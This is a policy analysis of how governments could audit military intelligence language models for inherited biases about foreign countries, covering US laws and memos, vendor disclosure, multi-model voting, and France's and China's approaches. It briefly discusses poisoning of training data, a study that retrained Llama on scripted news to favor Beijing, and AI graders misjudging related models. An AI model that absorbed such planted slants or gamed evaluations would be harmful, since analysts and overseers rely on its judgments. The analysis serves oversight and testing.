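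The neutrality principle covers only partisan or ideological judgments that developers "intentionally" encode. If a model treats one state's troop movements as suspicious because web text is full of that state's wars, no developer encoded that suspicion. The principle might apply if the company's graders rewarded hostile answers about that state, but someone would have to show that the company intended this and that distrust of a foreign government is a partisan or ideological judgment. A buyer who has only the finished assistant would struggle to prove intent, because even researchers who have both the base and finished versions of a model disagree about where its country preferences come from.

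The exception for judgments that users can see would also allow a defense tool's system prompt to tell the model to distrust a certain ministry, as long as analysts can read the prompt. They could then take the instruction into account, which they can't do when the same assumption is in the weights.

The truth-seeking principle fits an inherited prior better because it applies regardless of how the prior arose. Either of the one-sided summaries of the collision between Arland and Besmar would probably violate it, since neither acknowledged that the evidence conflicted. It is harder to show that a numerical estimate violates the principle. Suppose the historical record supports a 15% to 35% chance of an attack, and the model gives 60%. The brigade may still attack, so nobody can show from one case that the answer was untruthful, and the office would need a pattern across many forecasts. The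 principle also protects justified differences between states, since a model that gave every state the same odds to look neutral would be less accurate.

Vought suggests in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents for a security operations center. That task is close to an analyst's work, and the same reasoning would apply to a tool that summarizes reports about foreign troops.

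### What an agency can ask a vendor

Every new solicitation for a language model must request the acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and summary "cards" on the model, system or data. A card may outline the training and list benchmark scores, but the developer chooses which scores. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for further information, some of which is relevant to country priors.

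| What the agency may request | What it could reveal about a country prior | What it would probably leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training steps that affect factual accuracy | Whether the developer filtered out state media or trained the model on international disputes | How much those steps changed the answers |
| Training done abroad, and changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules | A disposition from an earlier foreign developer | Priors from training in the United States |
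| System prompts, especially on incomplete or contradictory information | Standing instructions about sources or governments | Assumptions in the weights |
| Bias tests and their methods, such as paired prompts on political topics | A gap between countries, if the vendor looked for one | Any subject the vendor didn't test |
| Scores on ambiguous questions, in several languages where necessary | Whether the model is less accurate or honest in some languages | Which country the errors favor |
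| A reseller's changes, such as fine-tuning | Whether an audit of the original model still applies | The effect of the changes, unless the reseller measured it |

Paired prompts are the closest item on this list to a country-swap test. However, a vendor could meet the request with pairs about American politicians and report that its model treats both parties alike, without providing any results about Russia or France. The agency would have to ask about countries specifically, and the memo gives it no particular reason to.

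Agencies should also avoid, "where practicable", forcing a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. An agency therefore can't count on getting the base version of a closed model to compare with the finished one. If it buys through a reseller, it also needs the developer to cooperate. This could be a problem with Maven, which Palantir supplies but which runs other companies' language models.

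Vought advises agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. That remedy works only if someone detects the violation. He also advises agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components, which would help an office whose test results apply to only one version of a model.

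### The exemption for national security systems

M-26-04 is optional for most intelligence tools because it does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there as far as practicable. Federal law defines these systems to include those used for intelligence activities or the command of military forces, and those that handle classified information. The definition excludes routine administrative software, such as payroll.

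Maven on a classified network is therefore exempt. GenAI.mil is harder to categorize because staff use one platform for travel forms, planning and policy papers. The department might have to ask a vendor about bias in a model that fills in travel forms but not in one that assesses a neighboring army, depending on how it categorizes each use.

The requirements also do not apply to an office that obtains an open-weight model under a free license, though it should still check the model against both principles before using it. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

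### Objectivity as a purchasing criterion

A separate Pentagon order could cover the exempt systems. In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, by April 9. The department doesn't seem to have published any, so outsiders can't tell whether the office finished them or whether they include any questions about foreign countries. The strategy links objectivity to the absence of ideological "tuning", which suggests the main concern was political slant added in post-training.

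Objectivity is hard to define when the question is what an adversary intends. Suppose country A attacked after 30% of its past troop movements and country B after 5%, and a model uses those rates as its starting estimates. The model is objective if that means agreeing with the record, but not if it means giving the same answer whichever country is named. Agreement with the record is also hard to check, because analysts disagree about which past cases to count, and testing the model against new events can take months or years.

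The department could instead score the model against its own analysts' answers. This is quick, but it measures agreement with the department's view. If the department then prefers the highest-scoring models, vendors have a reason to train for that agreement. A model trained this way would be unlikely to expose the analysts' mistaken assumptions.

A benchmark could avoid part of this difficulty by testing tasks in which the facts are fixed. For example, the Pentagon could adapt the Poli-Bias design without agreeing on anyone's intentions. The adapted benchmark would detect unequal judgments of past conduct but not unequal expectations about what a country will do next, and warning work depends mostly on forecasting.

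The same strategy required the department to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They expect the department to favor speed when weighing the cost of new security requirements against the benefits. On that reasoning, the department could easily accept a country prior that causes no visible failure.

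### The fiscal 2026 defense act

Congress sets policy and authorizes spending for the Pentagon each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes the main ones.

Section 1532 addresses foreign influence by banning products based on their origin. The department may not use or buy AI from DeepSeek, the related company High Flyer, or China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. This excludes the models in which US government testers found the most Chinese Communist Party narratives. The ban does not address the assumptions in American models, and the section may not settle whether it covers an American company's retrained version of a Chinese model, such as Perplexity's R1 1776.

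The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, and testers may need such a waiver. An office repeating Bladon and Bent's experiment would be working with banned products, because four of the seven pairs of base and chat models they compared came from Chinese companies.

Section 1512 requires a security policy for the department's AI that covers data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading material in a model's training data. The state-coordinated articles that Waight and colleagues found in web data may not fit this definition, because the Chinese government had newspapers print them to influence readers, probably not to attack a language model. The articles could still affect a model, but a reviewer looking for an attacker might not consider them.

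Section 1533 offers the best legal basis for a country test. It creates a team, led by the department's chief AI office, that must write a standard framework for assessing the models in use and guidelines for evaluating future ones. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation of how a model was developed, and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles, adopted in 2020, commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". Unlike the neutrality principle, this one applies regardless of motive, so it could cover a prior that a model absorbed from web text.

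The team decides whether to test for unequal treatment of countries. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum level of performance and left terms such as "ultimate use case-based risk" undefined. The team could count unequal treatment of countries as a form of unintended bias, or it could read the principle as being about people, such as service members of different races, and never test how countries are treated.

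The act also leaves out many of the tools that matter most here. The department must assess only "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year, and it can skip any that it uses solely for research or testing. GenAI.mil qualifies, with more than a million users, but a tool that 60 analysts use to follow one country's army would not, even if its summaries reached a combatant commander. Basumallik and colleagues raise the same concern about powerful systems that only a few people can use.

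Two more sections apply to the intelligence agencies. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, section 6602 requires agency heads to track and evaluate the AI they buy or develop for eight qualities, including efficacy, fairness and trustworthiness. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group ARI, adds that this involves documenting a model's limitations and the origin of its data, and continuing to test it. The Congressional Research Service explains that section 6603 calls for testing standards on the same qualities and covers the use of publicly available models in classified environments.

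Section 6603 fits an analyst using a commercial model on a classified network more closely than any other provision in the act. Its list of qualities is broad enough to include country priors but doesn't mention them. "Fairness" usually refers to the treatment of people, so an agency would have a better argument for testing for them under efficacy or trustworthiness. The agency will also have difficulty documenting the origin of the data, because developers of commercial models seldom disclose it in detail.

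Section 6602 also promotes reusing AI systems across agencies, especially systems that can be reused "without significant modification", as Lawfare quotes the text. Reuse would spare each agency from repeating the same tests, but it could also give several agencies the same slant, with no disagreement between them to reveal it.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on June 5, applies to the agencies and systems that M-26-04 exempts. Its bias clause prohibits those agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias". Like the neutrality principle, the clause concerns purpose, so read literally it does not cover a prior that nobody intended.

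As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

The memorandum also requires testing, but testers could apply its definitions without checking for a country prior. "Reliability" means performing as required without failure, and "robustness" means maintaining performance in varied circumstances. A model that always overestimates the threat from one state could satisfy both definitions, unless the agency had required accurate estimates across countries.

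Two follow-up documents should add more detail. One is a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which was due by September 3, 2026. The White House wants it to match the rules for other federal systems as far as is appropriate. If the policy includes the questions from M-26-04, intelligence agencies would have to ask vendors those questions, which they are now only encouraged to do.

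The other document sets standard methods for testing and evaluation. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had until October 3 to submit it to two White House officials. Those officials review the methods before publication, which is to happen only "where appropriate", and parts may be classified. Even if the deadline was met, an outside researcher may never learn whether the methods include a country-swap test.

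Another clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system that US personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in 2026, as Biddle recounts, the Pentagon and Anthropic had clashed over what limits the company could place on military use of its models. The clause does not address what the model assumes about other countries.

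Requiring vendors to get approval before they change a model could still help with testing, because the office would know when its earlier results no longer apply. But the memorandum doesn't define a material change, and routine post-training might shift a country gap without counting as one. The rule also covers improvements, so a vendor that corrected a slanted prior might have to wait for approval before defense users received the correction.

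### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that the companies and the White House signed in September.

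An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. It would cover country priors only if the standards or the company's own procedures included them. The six companies that made the promise include only four of the eight with which the Pentagon announced agreements in May for its classified networks: Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The other four, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection, are not among the six.

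### Thirty-day deployment and later assessments

The deadlines for deploying models and for assessing them are far apart.

| Date | What is due | Where the deadline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after a model's public release | Deployment in the department | January 2026 strategy |
| April 9, 2026 | Objectivity benchmarks | January 2026 strategy |
| October 3, 2026 | Standard testing methods, for White House review | NSPM-11 |
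| June 1, 2027 | Framework for assessing models | Section 1533 |
| December 11, 2027 | Expiry of M-26-04, unless extended | M-26-04 |
| January 1, 2028 | Assessments of major systems | Section 1533 |

ChatGPT Mil and the government version of Grok went live on August 31, 2026. They could be in use for 16 months before section 1533 requires their assessments to be finished, and by then their vendors will probably have replaced the underlying models. M-26-04 is due to expire three weeks before the assessment deadline. Basumallik and colleagues note that NSPM-11 ordered a separate procurement review within 120 days, and that it is unclear how that review will fit with the guidelines under section 1533.

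The department must brief the defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone, so Congress can check on progress in the meantime. Even with fast deployment, an office that has its country-swap cases ready can run them within the 30 days, though forecasts and trials with analysts would take longer.

The fiscal 2027 defense bill could write the 30-day goal into law. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July 2026 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October, the Senate text under discussion was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December, lawmakers were still considering what to add on chip exports, The Washington Sun reported. Any of the AI provisions may therefore change or disappear.

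The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains the subcommittee text from May, which the House may have amended before its vote. The bill would create a framework for putting new models on department-wide platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include security tests, faster authorization and a registry of each system's versions and performance. The bill does not list bias among the framework's elements, and the metrics it specifies measure how long deployment takes. The registry would still be useful because it would let an office match a test result to the exact version that analysts were using.

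The same text would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A vulnerability could be any "systemic issue" that might materially affect a mission, so a measured country prior could qualify. Employees and contractors who reported one in good faith would be protected from retaliation, and the program would give investigators a way to obtain logs and information about the model. But analysts can report only the slants they notice, and omissions from a summary are hard to spot.

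A further section would update the department's policy on AI systems that "materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. Such systems would need audit trails and testing in proportion to the risk. The policy would clearly cover a tool that recommends targets, but it might not cover one that summarizes a neighbor's troop movements, even if a commander later relied on the summary when deciding whether to strike.

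The Senate committee's bill goes further on oversight of military AI. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) describes the bill's requirements for validation and testing, list of prohibited uses and central store of incident reports. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee stresses human judgment and responsibility but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

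Some section titles in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) suggest closer links to country priors. Section 1650 concerns "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs. If that means an output must identify the documents behind it, a reviewer could see when a model had used only one government's account. Section 1652 concerns a "functional bill of materials" for AI. This would help a buyer trace a disposition to its source if it listed training data and earlier versions of the model, but not if it listed only software components. Section 1646 would add alternative models to the department's generative AI platform, which could let analysts compare answers from different vendors.

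### What the Pentagon asked of OpenAI

A contract can require behavior that no law mentions. The clearest public example is update P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, which contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle found the request in papers that the government released in The Intercept's lawsuit.

OpenAI says it never agreed to this wording. Its spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft, the company rejected the language, and the department agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also denies that the final contract contains the phrase. The records leave some doubt. The Intercept requested only final, signed documents, and none of those released is marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6, 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the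 clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause, so the document shows that the department was willing to negotiate over how a model responds. Nothing comparable on country priors is publicly known. However, the contracts let the department supply test datasets, which could have included country-swap cases, and the redacted deliverables could include a test for bias.

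A model with a low overall refusal rate can still treat countries unequally. Suppose an office sends a model 1,000 requests, 100 of them about one country, and the model refuses 20, or 2%. If 18 of those refusals concern that country, the model refuses 18% of requests about it and about 0.2% of the rest. This model would still meet a contract that specified only the overall rate.

Training a model to refuse less could also reduce some bias while making the rest harder to notice. In the Poli-Bias audit, some models treated countries unequally largely because they refused a task, or rejected the stated facts, for only one side. Fewer refusals would remove part of that gap. But an analyst can see a refusal. If the model answers instead and its answer reflects the same assumption about the country, the analyst may not notice that assumption in the draft.

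## Ways to give buyers the power to audit

Most tests for a country prior depend on something the vendor controls, such as an earlier version of the model, a record of what changed, or permission to test at all. Governments have five ways to reduce that dependence. They can require vendors to disclose their training sources and post-training aims and give access to the base model. They can have their own staff or cleared outside auditors test the finished model without that access. They can buy several models and compare the answers, bar vendors based in certain countries, or train and adapt models themselves.

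| Option | Priors it could reveal | Priors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and base-model access | Those that post-training added, removed or strengthened | Those on subjects that nobody tests |
| Testing the finished model only | Any gap that the test cases cover | The training stage that a gap came from |
| Several models | Those on which the models differ | Those that all the models share |
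| Exclusion by country | None, though it keeps some out | Everything in the permitted models |
| Government training | Any, if the government keeps every version | Those that the testers share |

### Disclosure and base checkpoints

A base checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved after pretraining and before post-training. With it, an office can find out which of the two stages caused a gap, which affects the remedy. A vendor can redo post-training without repeating pretraining, but if the gap comes from the web text used in pretraining, even switching vendors may not help.

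A list of training sources would not reveal most of the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found, because that text was not on official sites. It would be better for the vendor to search its data for wording the auditor supplies and report how much matches. A statement of post-training aims is short enough to read and might include the instructions graders received on disputed borders. But aims don't always predict results, and a preference can spread to subjects that no instruction mentions.

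Vendors mainly object that this would give away trade secrets, because how a company chooses and filters its data is part of what distinguishes its model from others. They also argue that it would be a security risk, because every extra copy of the weights is another copy that could be stolen, and a base model has none of the later training that makes an assistant refuse dangerous requests.

Both objections are much weaker if the weights never leave the company. The auditor could send cases through a restricted connection and receive only the probabilities of the possible answers. The auditor then couldn't probe the model's internals and would have to trust that the vendor is running the right checkpoint. The vendor should also have to declare any instruction data used to train the "base" model, because buyers may not be able to check this themselves, as Bladon and Bent couldn't for GLM.

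An office that buys software the usual way has little leverage to ask for any of this. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that federal agencies most often buy AI as commercial software, on commercial terms. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warned that a defense bill then before Congress would roll back testing requirements and suppliers' data disclosures. Those disclosures concern costs rather than training data, but an office that can't make a supplier justify its price is unlikely to get a base checkpoint.

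### Testing the finished model

An auditor who has only the finished model can still measure how the deployed tool treats the countries an analyst covers, which is what matters most to the analyst. The vendor doesn't have to reveal how it trained the model, so this option is the easiest to apply to every supplier. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the plan for national security agencies as independent evaluation, standard methods and a dedicated test range. Bertrand Rondepierre, who directs the French defense ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, told a parliamentary committee that the agency similarly audits outside tools for security and "alignment" before use (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). He didn't explain what the alignment audit covers, so it's unclear whether it includes assumptions about countries.

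The main objection to audits is that they take time. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon's 2025 awards to four AI companies allowed. She considers independent assessment a long-standing core requirement for military systems, and noted that the department had recently cut its operational test office in half. Other countries also face pressure to buy quickly. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, includes Ukraine and the United Kingdom as well as the United States in its case studies of faster military AI procurement.

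Suppliers also object to the cost of testing, but the computing is cheap. Comparing three pairs of countries, with 830 pairs of cases for each and 60 answers per pair of cases, takes about 150,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, this costs about $1,500. Cleared staff and writing realistic cases each cost far more. Delay is a stronger objection, because a vendor can lose a sale while waiting for an accredited tester. A fixed deadline for the tester would help. If the tester missed it, the office could use the model provisionally on work that doesn't involve judgments about other states.

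### Three models and a majority vote

An office that can't look inside any model might buy three and compare them. Suppose each must say whether a troop movement is an exercise, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If the models always err on the same cases, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the office has paid for two models that add nothing. To estimate what happens in between, suppose that in a share c of cases the three models answer as one, and in the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then c, and

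wrong majority = c × 20% + (1 − c) × 10.4%

| Correlation between errors | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding more models never brings the majority's error rate below 10%, which is roughly the rate for three independent models. Unanimous errors are the most dangerous, because an analyst who sees three models agree has little reason to check. They are 13 times as common at a correlation of 0.5 as when errors are independent.

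*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and provides the best evidence on how independent they are. One of its datasets contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Having the same developer raised this rate by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and pairs of accurate models made more similar errors even when different companies had built them on different architectures. The most accurate models, which an office would most want to buy, are therefore probably among the least independent.

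The 60% measures how often two wrong models choose the same option, not how often they are wrong together, so it can't be used as c in the formula. Flawed questions also account for some of the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models in its sample got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, but in some of these cases the models agreed because the test was faulty.

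A model's agreement with itself doesn't guarantee that it is right, either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed repeated answers to hard science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts at a question gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a small exploratory comparison, GPT and Claude models also shared some of their confident errors more often than chance would explain, though this was clear only for the two smaller Claude models.

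All three papers used questions with an answer key, and none tested priors about countries. How independent models are of one another on those priors probably depends on the training stage. Bladon and Bent's base models mostly agreed about China, while the finished versions differed widely. Comparing vendors' models is therefore likely to reveal a preference that one company's post-training created, but to miss an assumption that every model learned from the same English-language news. Averaging the models' probabilities has the same weakness, because if every model overstates the threat from a country by 0.6 in log-odds, so does the average.

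The comparison is still worth making where an office already has access to several vendors, as long as it investigates disagreements and doesn't treat agreement as confirmation. Nguyen and Horowitz explain that the US government brings in rival vendors to keep any single company from becoming a choke point. A second supplier can serve that different purpose by keeping the service running, even if it doesn't provide an independent check.

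### Exclusion by country

Banning suppliers from a rival state is quick and requires no testing. The best argument for a ban is that some models favor their maker's country, and that a foreign government could order a developer to build a position into its model. The United States already bans Chinese models from Pentagon use.

But a ban does nothing about the models that remain. It also relies on a company's nationality, which may not match the model's history. The 70-billion-parameter R1 1776, for example, began as a Meta model that DeepSeek and then Perplexity modified. A rule based on the first developer would treat it as American, while a rule that counts every developer would exclude it because DeepSeek is Chinese.

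Excluding foreign models also makes it harder to compare models. A model from a rival state is a poor choice for drafting assessments, but its output is more likely than a domestic model's to contradict an assumption that everyone in the office shares. A government could keep the ban for operational use and let testers run foreign models on isolated machines, where the models can't send data out or influence a real product.

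### France and Mistral

France has gone furthest among Western states in tying its military's language models to a national company. In March 2025, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces and Mistral, a Paris start-up, announced a partnership. The ministry said it aimed for technological sovereignty, through joint research and products for the French forces. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The models will run on France's own infrastructure, and Mistral will fine-tune them on defense data, according to Marchandon (2026) in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, mentions drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions among the uses.

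This gives France control over where the models run, who sees the data and how Mistral adapts them. Mistral still does the pretraining, for general customers, so the French versions can inherit priors just as American ones can. Rondepierre told the committee in January 2025 that retraining a large language model for defense would occupy the ministry's entire supercomputer. He also acknowledged that France still had to rely on technology controlled by foreign private companies, and wanted the ability to work alone in case models stopped being openly available.

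France has since acquired a larger machine, Asgard, but *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that the American company Hewlett-Packard designed it and that it runs on Nvidia chips. Depending on American suppliers for hardware doesn't affect a model's priors, such as what it assumes about Russia, but it does limit how often a government can retrain the model.

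National control can also conflict with cooperation. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France failed to win European funding for Arcadia, a command-and-control program involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, partly because the project seemed too French. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the French arms procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD. An open architecture would make it easier to replace a model that failed an audit.

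### Llama and DeepSeek in the Chinese military

Chinese military researchers have built tools on foreign models as well as domestic ones. In June 2024, six researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that Meta called the use unauthorized. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, the researchers demonstrated ChatBIT on tasks including situational analysis and mission support.

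Domestic models have since become prominent. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of military procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. They describe the adoption of DeepSeek as both a technical step and a political success in "algorithmic sovereignty". CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also reports requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek. These documents show what the military wants to buy, but not how well the tools work or how many analysts use them.

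Some Chinese researchers worry about inherited priors in almost the same terms as Western researchers do. *Artificial Eyes*, a report on generative AI in Chinese military intelligence (Haver, 2025), describes an article from a police university which warned that ChatGPT, trained largely on English text, could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work, and that careless use would undermine the Communist Party's ideological leadership of that work. Chinese regulators have similarly pressed for generative AI to follow the official ideology. But Haver warns that models built to conform to Party ideology, or trained on ideologically biased assessments, could make Chinese intelligence less objective.

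Comparing ChatBIT with the original Llama model on cases about countries would be a useful test of what retraining does to a foreign model, but no such test appears to be public. Waight and colleagues made the same Llama model more favorable to Beijing by training it on scripted news. Military retraining could have had a similar effect on ChatBIT, or it could have left most of the American model's assumptions in place.

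### Whether a home-built model removes a prior

Training under national control can remove a prior that a foreign developer added. It can also correct a mistaken base rate. An agency's archive may record hundreds of exercises that ended without incident and never made the news, and a model trained on those outcomes could make better estimates than one trained on web text.

The archive also contains the agency's past judgments, and a model trained on those will tend to repeat them. Suppose a neighbor's troop movements have ended in an attack 30% of the time, but the agency's analysts have long assumed 60%. If a foreign model gave an estimate of 30%, the analysts would at least debate the figure. An estimate of 60% from a home-built model would look well informed to them, and they would take it as support for their assumption even though the model had learned the figure from them. By taking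 national control of the model, the buyer would have replaced a foreign prior with one that it shares and is less likely to notice.

The strongest argument for government training is therefore that it gives the government access to the model, not that it makes the model neutral. A government that trains a model, or supervises the training, can keep every checkpoint and run any test it likes. It still needs testers who don't share the office's assumptions, perhaps from another agency or an allied country. It should also take base rates from records of what happened rather than from finished assessments.

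The main objection is cost. France plans to spend more than €2 billion on defense AI by 2030, and in early 2025 Rondepierre still judged that training foundation models would use all his computing capacity. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argue that Washington should accept some inefficiency and upfront cost to rebuild its own expertise. They write that the military has limited capacity to oversee the models and data that guide its operations because it mostly rents its AI. They don't call for breaking completely with commercial technology. A government could follow their advice by paying for testers and keeping control of its adaptation data, without pretraining its own model.

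### The case against policy by contract

Laws could impose any of these options, but a procurement contract is the quickest route. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that contracts are a weak foundation for military AI policy. They bind only the parties that sign them, and the public often can't read them. Many recent deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules and have only the dispute process the parties negotiate. If the military uses a model through another company's platform, the developer's own agreement with the government may not control that use. Legal remedies tend to arrive months or years after the disputed conduct.

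The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues the opposite, that procurement lets states turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements while a system's design can still change. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) adds that the Pentagon buys more technology than any other federal department, so its terms can become de facto rules for the industry.

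Tillipman is mainly concerned with limits on the government's own conduct, such as domestic surveillance. Contracts are a poor tool for that because the government interprets the terms that restrain it. An audit clause restrains the supplier, and the buyer has its own reasons to enforce it, so her argument is weaker here. But several of her points still hold. A clause in one contract doesn't help an office that uses the same model under another, and a later administration can drop the clause without a vote. A department in a hurry may never ask for one. A statute could require every agency to include an audit clause but leave the technical details to the contract.

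Her warning about termination applies fully here, because an audit clause whose only penalty is cancellation would rarely lead to action. She cites a report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the government would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying it until a replacement was ready. Months after the break with Anthropic, some of the classified work had still not moved.

### What an audit clause should contain

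The vendor should disclose the exact model version in use, every model it descends from, and every company that has changed its weights. It should also describe the post-training on international disputes, provide its system prompts, and let the auditor run cases on the base checkpoint through a restricted connection. Subcontractors must have the same duties, because the company that signs the contract may not have trained the model.

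A government laboratory or a cleared auditor should test the tool as analysts use it, with its system prompt and documents in place. Neither the vendor nor a competitor should choose the auditor. The test cases should stay private and run on machines whose logs the vendor can't read. Otherwise, the cases could end up in the next round of training. If the auditor uses another AI model to grade answers, people need to check a sample of the grades. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models related to the judge.

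The retest clause should list the events that require a new test, since vendors and buyers may disagree about what counts as a significant change.

| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New weights, including a compressed copy | All the country cases |
| New system prompt or document collection | Cases on the countries that the office covers |
| Use in another language | The same cases in that language |
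| A war or change of regime in a covered country | The accepted base rates, then that country's cases |
| Six months without a reported change | A fresh sample, in case something changed unannounced |

The system prompt belongs on the list because changing a few lines of it can quickly change a model's behavior. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, attributes Grok's praise of Adolf Hitler in 2025 to such a change.

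The parties need to agree before the test on what counts as passing and failing. For example, if the record supports a 15% to 35% chance of attack for one country, the model passes when the whole confidence interval for its average estimate lies inside that range and fails when the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval lies only partly inside the range, the test needs more cases. After a failure, the office should tell analysts which country the error concerns and whether the estimates are too high or too low, and stop using the tool for judgments about that country. The vendor then gets a fixed period, such as 30 days, to correct the model or restore an earlier version that passed. The June 2026 memorandum may require the government to approve the change, so the government should promise a quick decision.

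The retest should use new cases and include other countries, since training that fixes one gap can open another. If the model fails again, the office could withhold part of the payment, and cancel the contract only when a replacement has passed the same test. If a gap disappears when the tester removes the office's own prompt and documents, the office has to correct those itself, and the vendor shouldn't pay for it.
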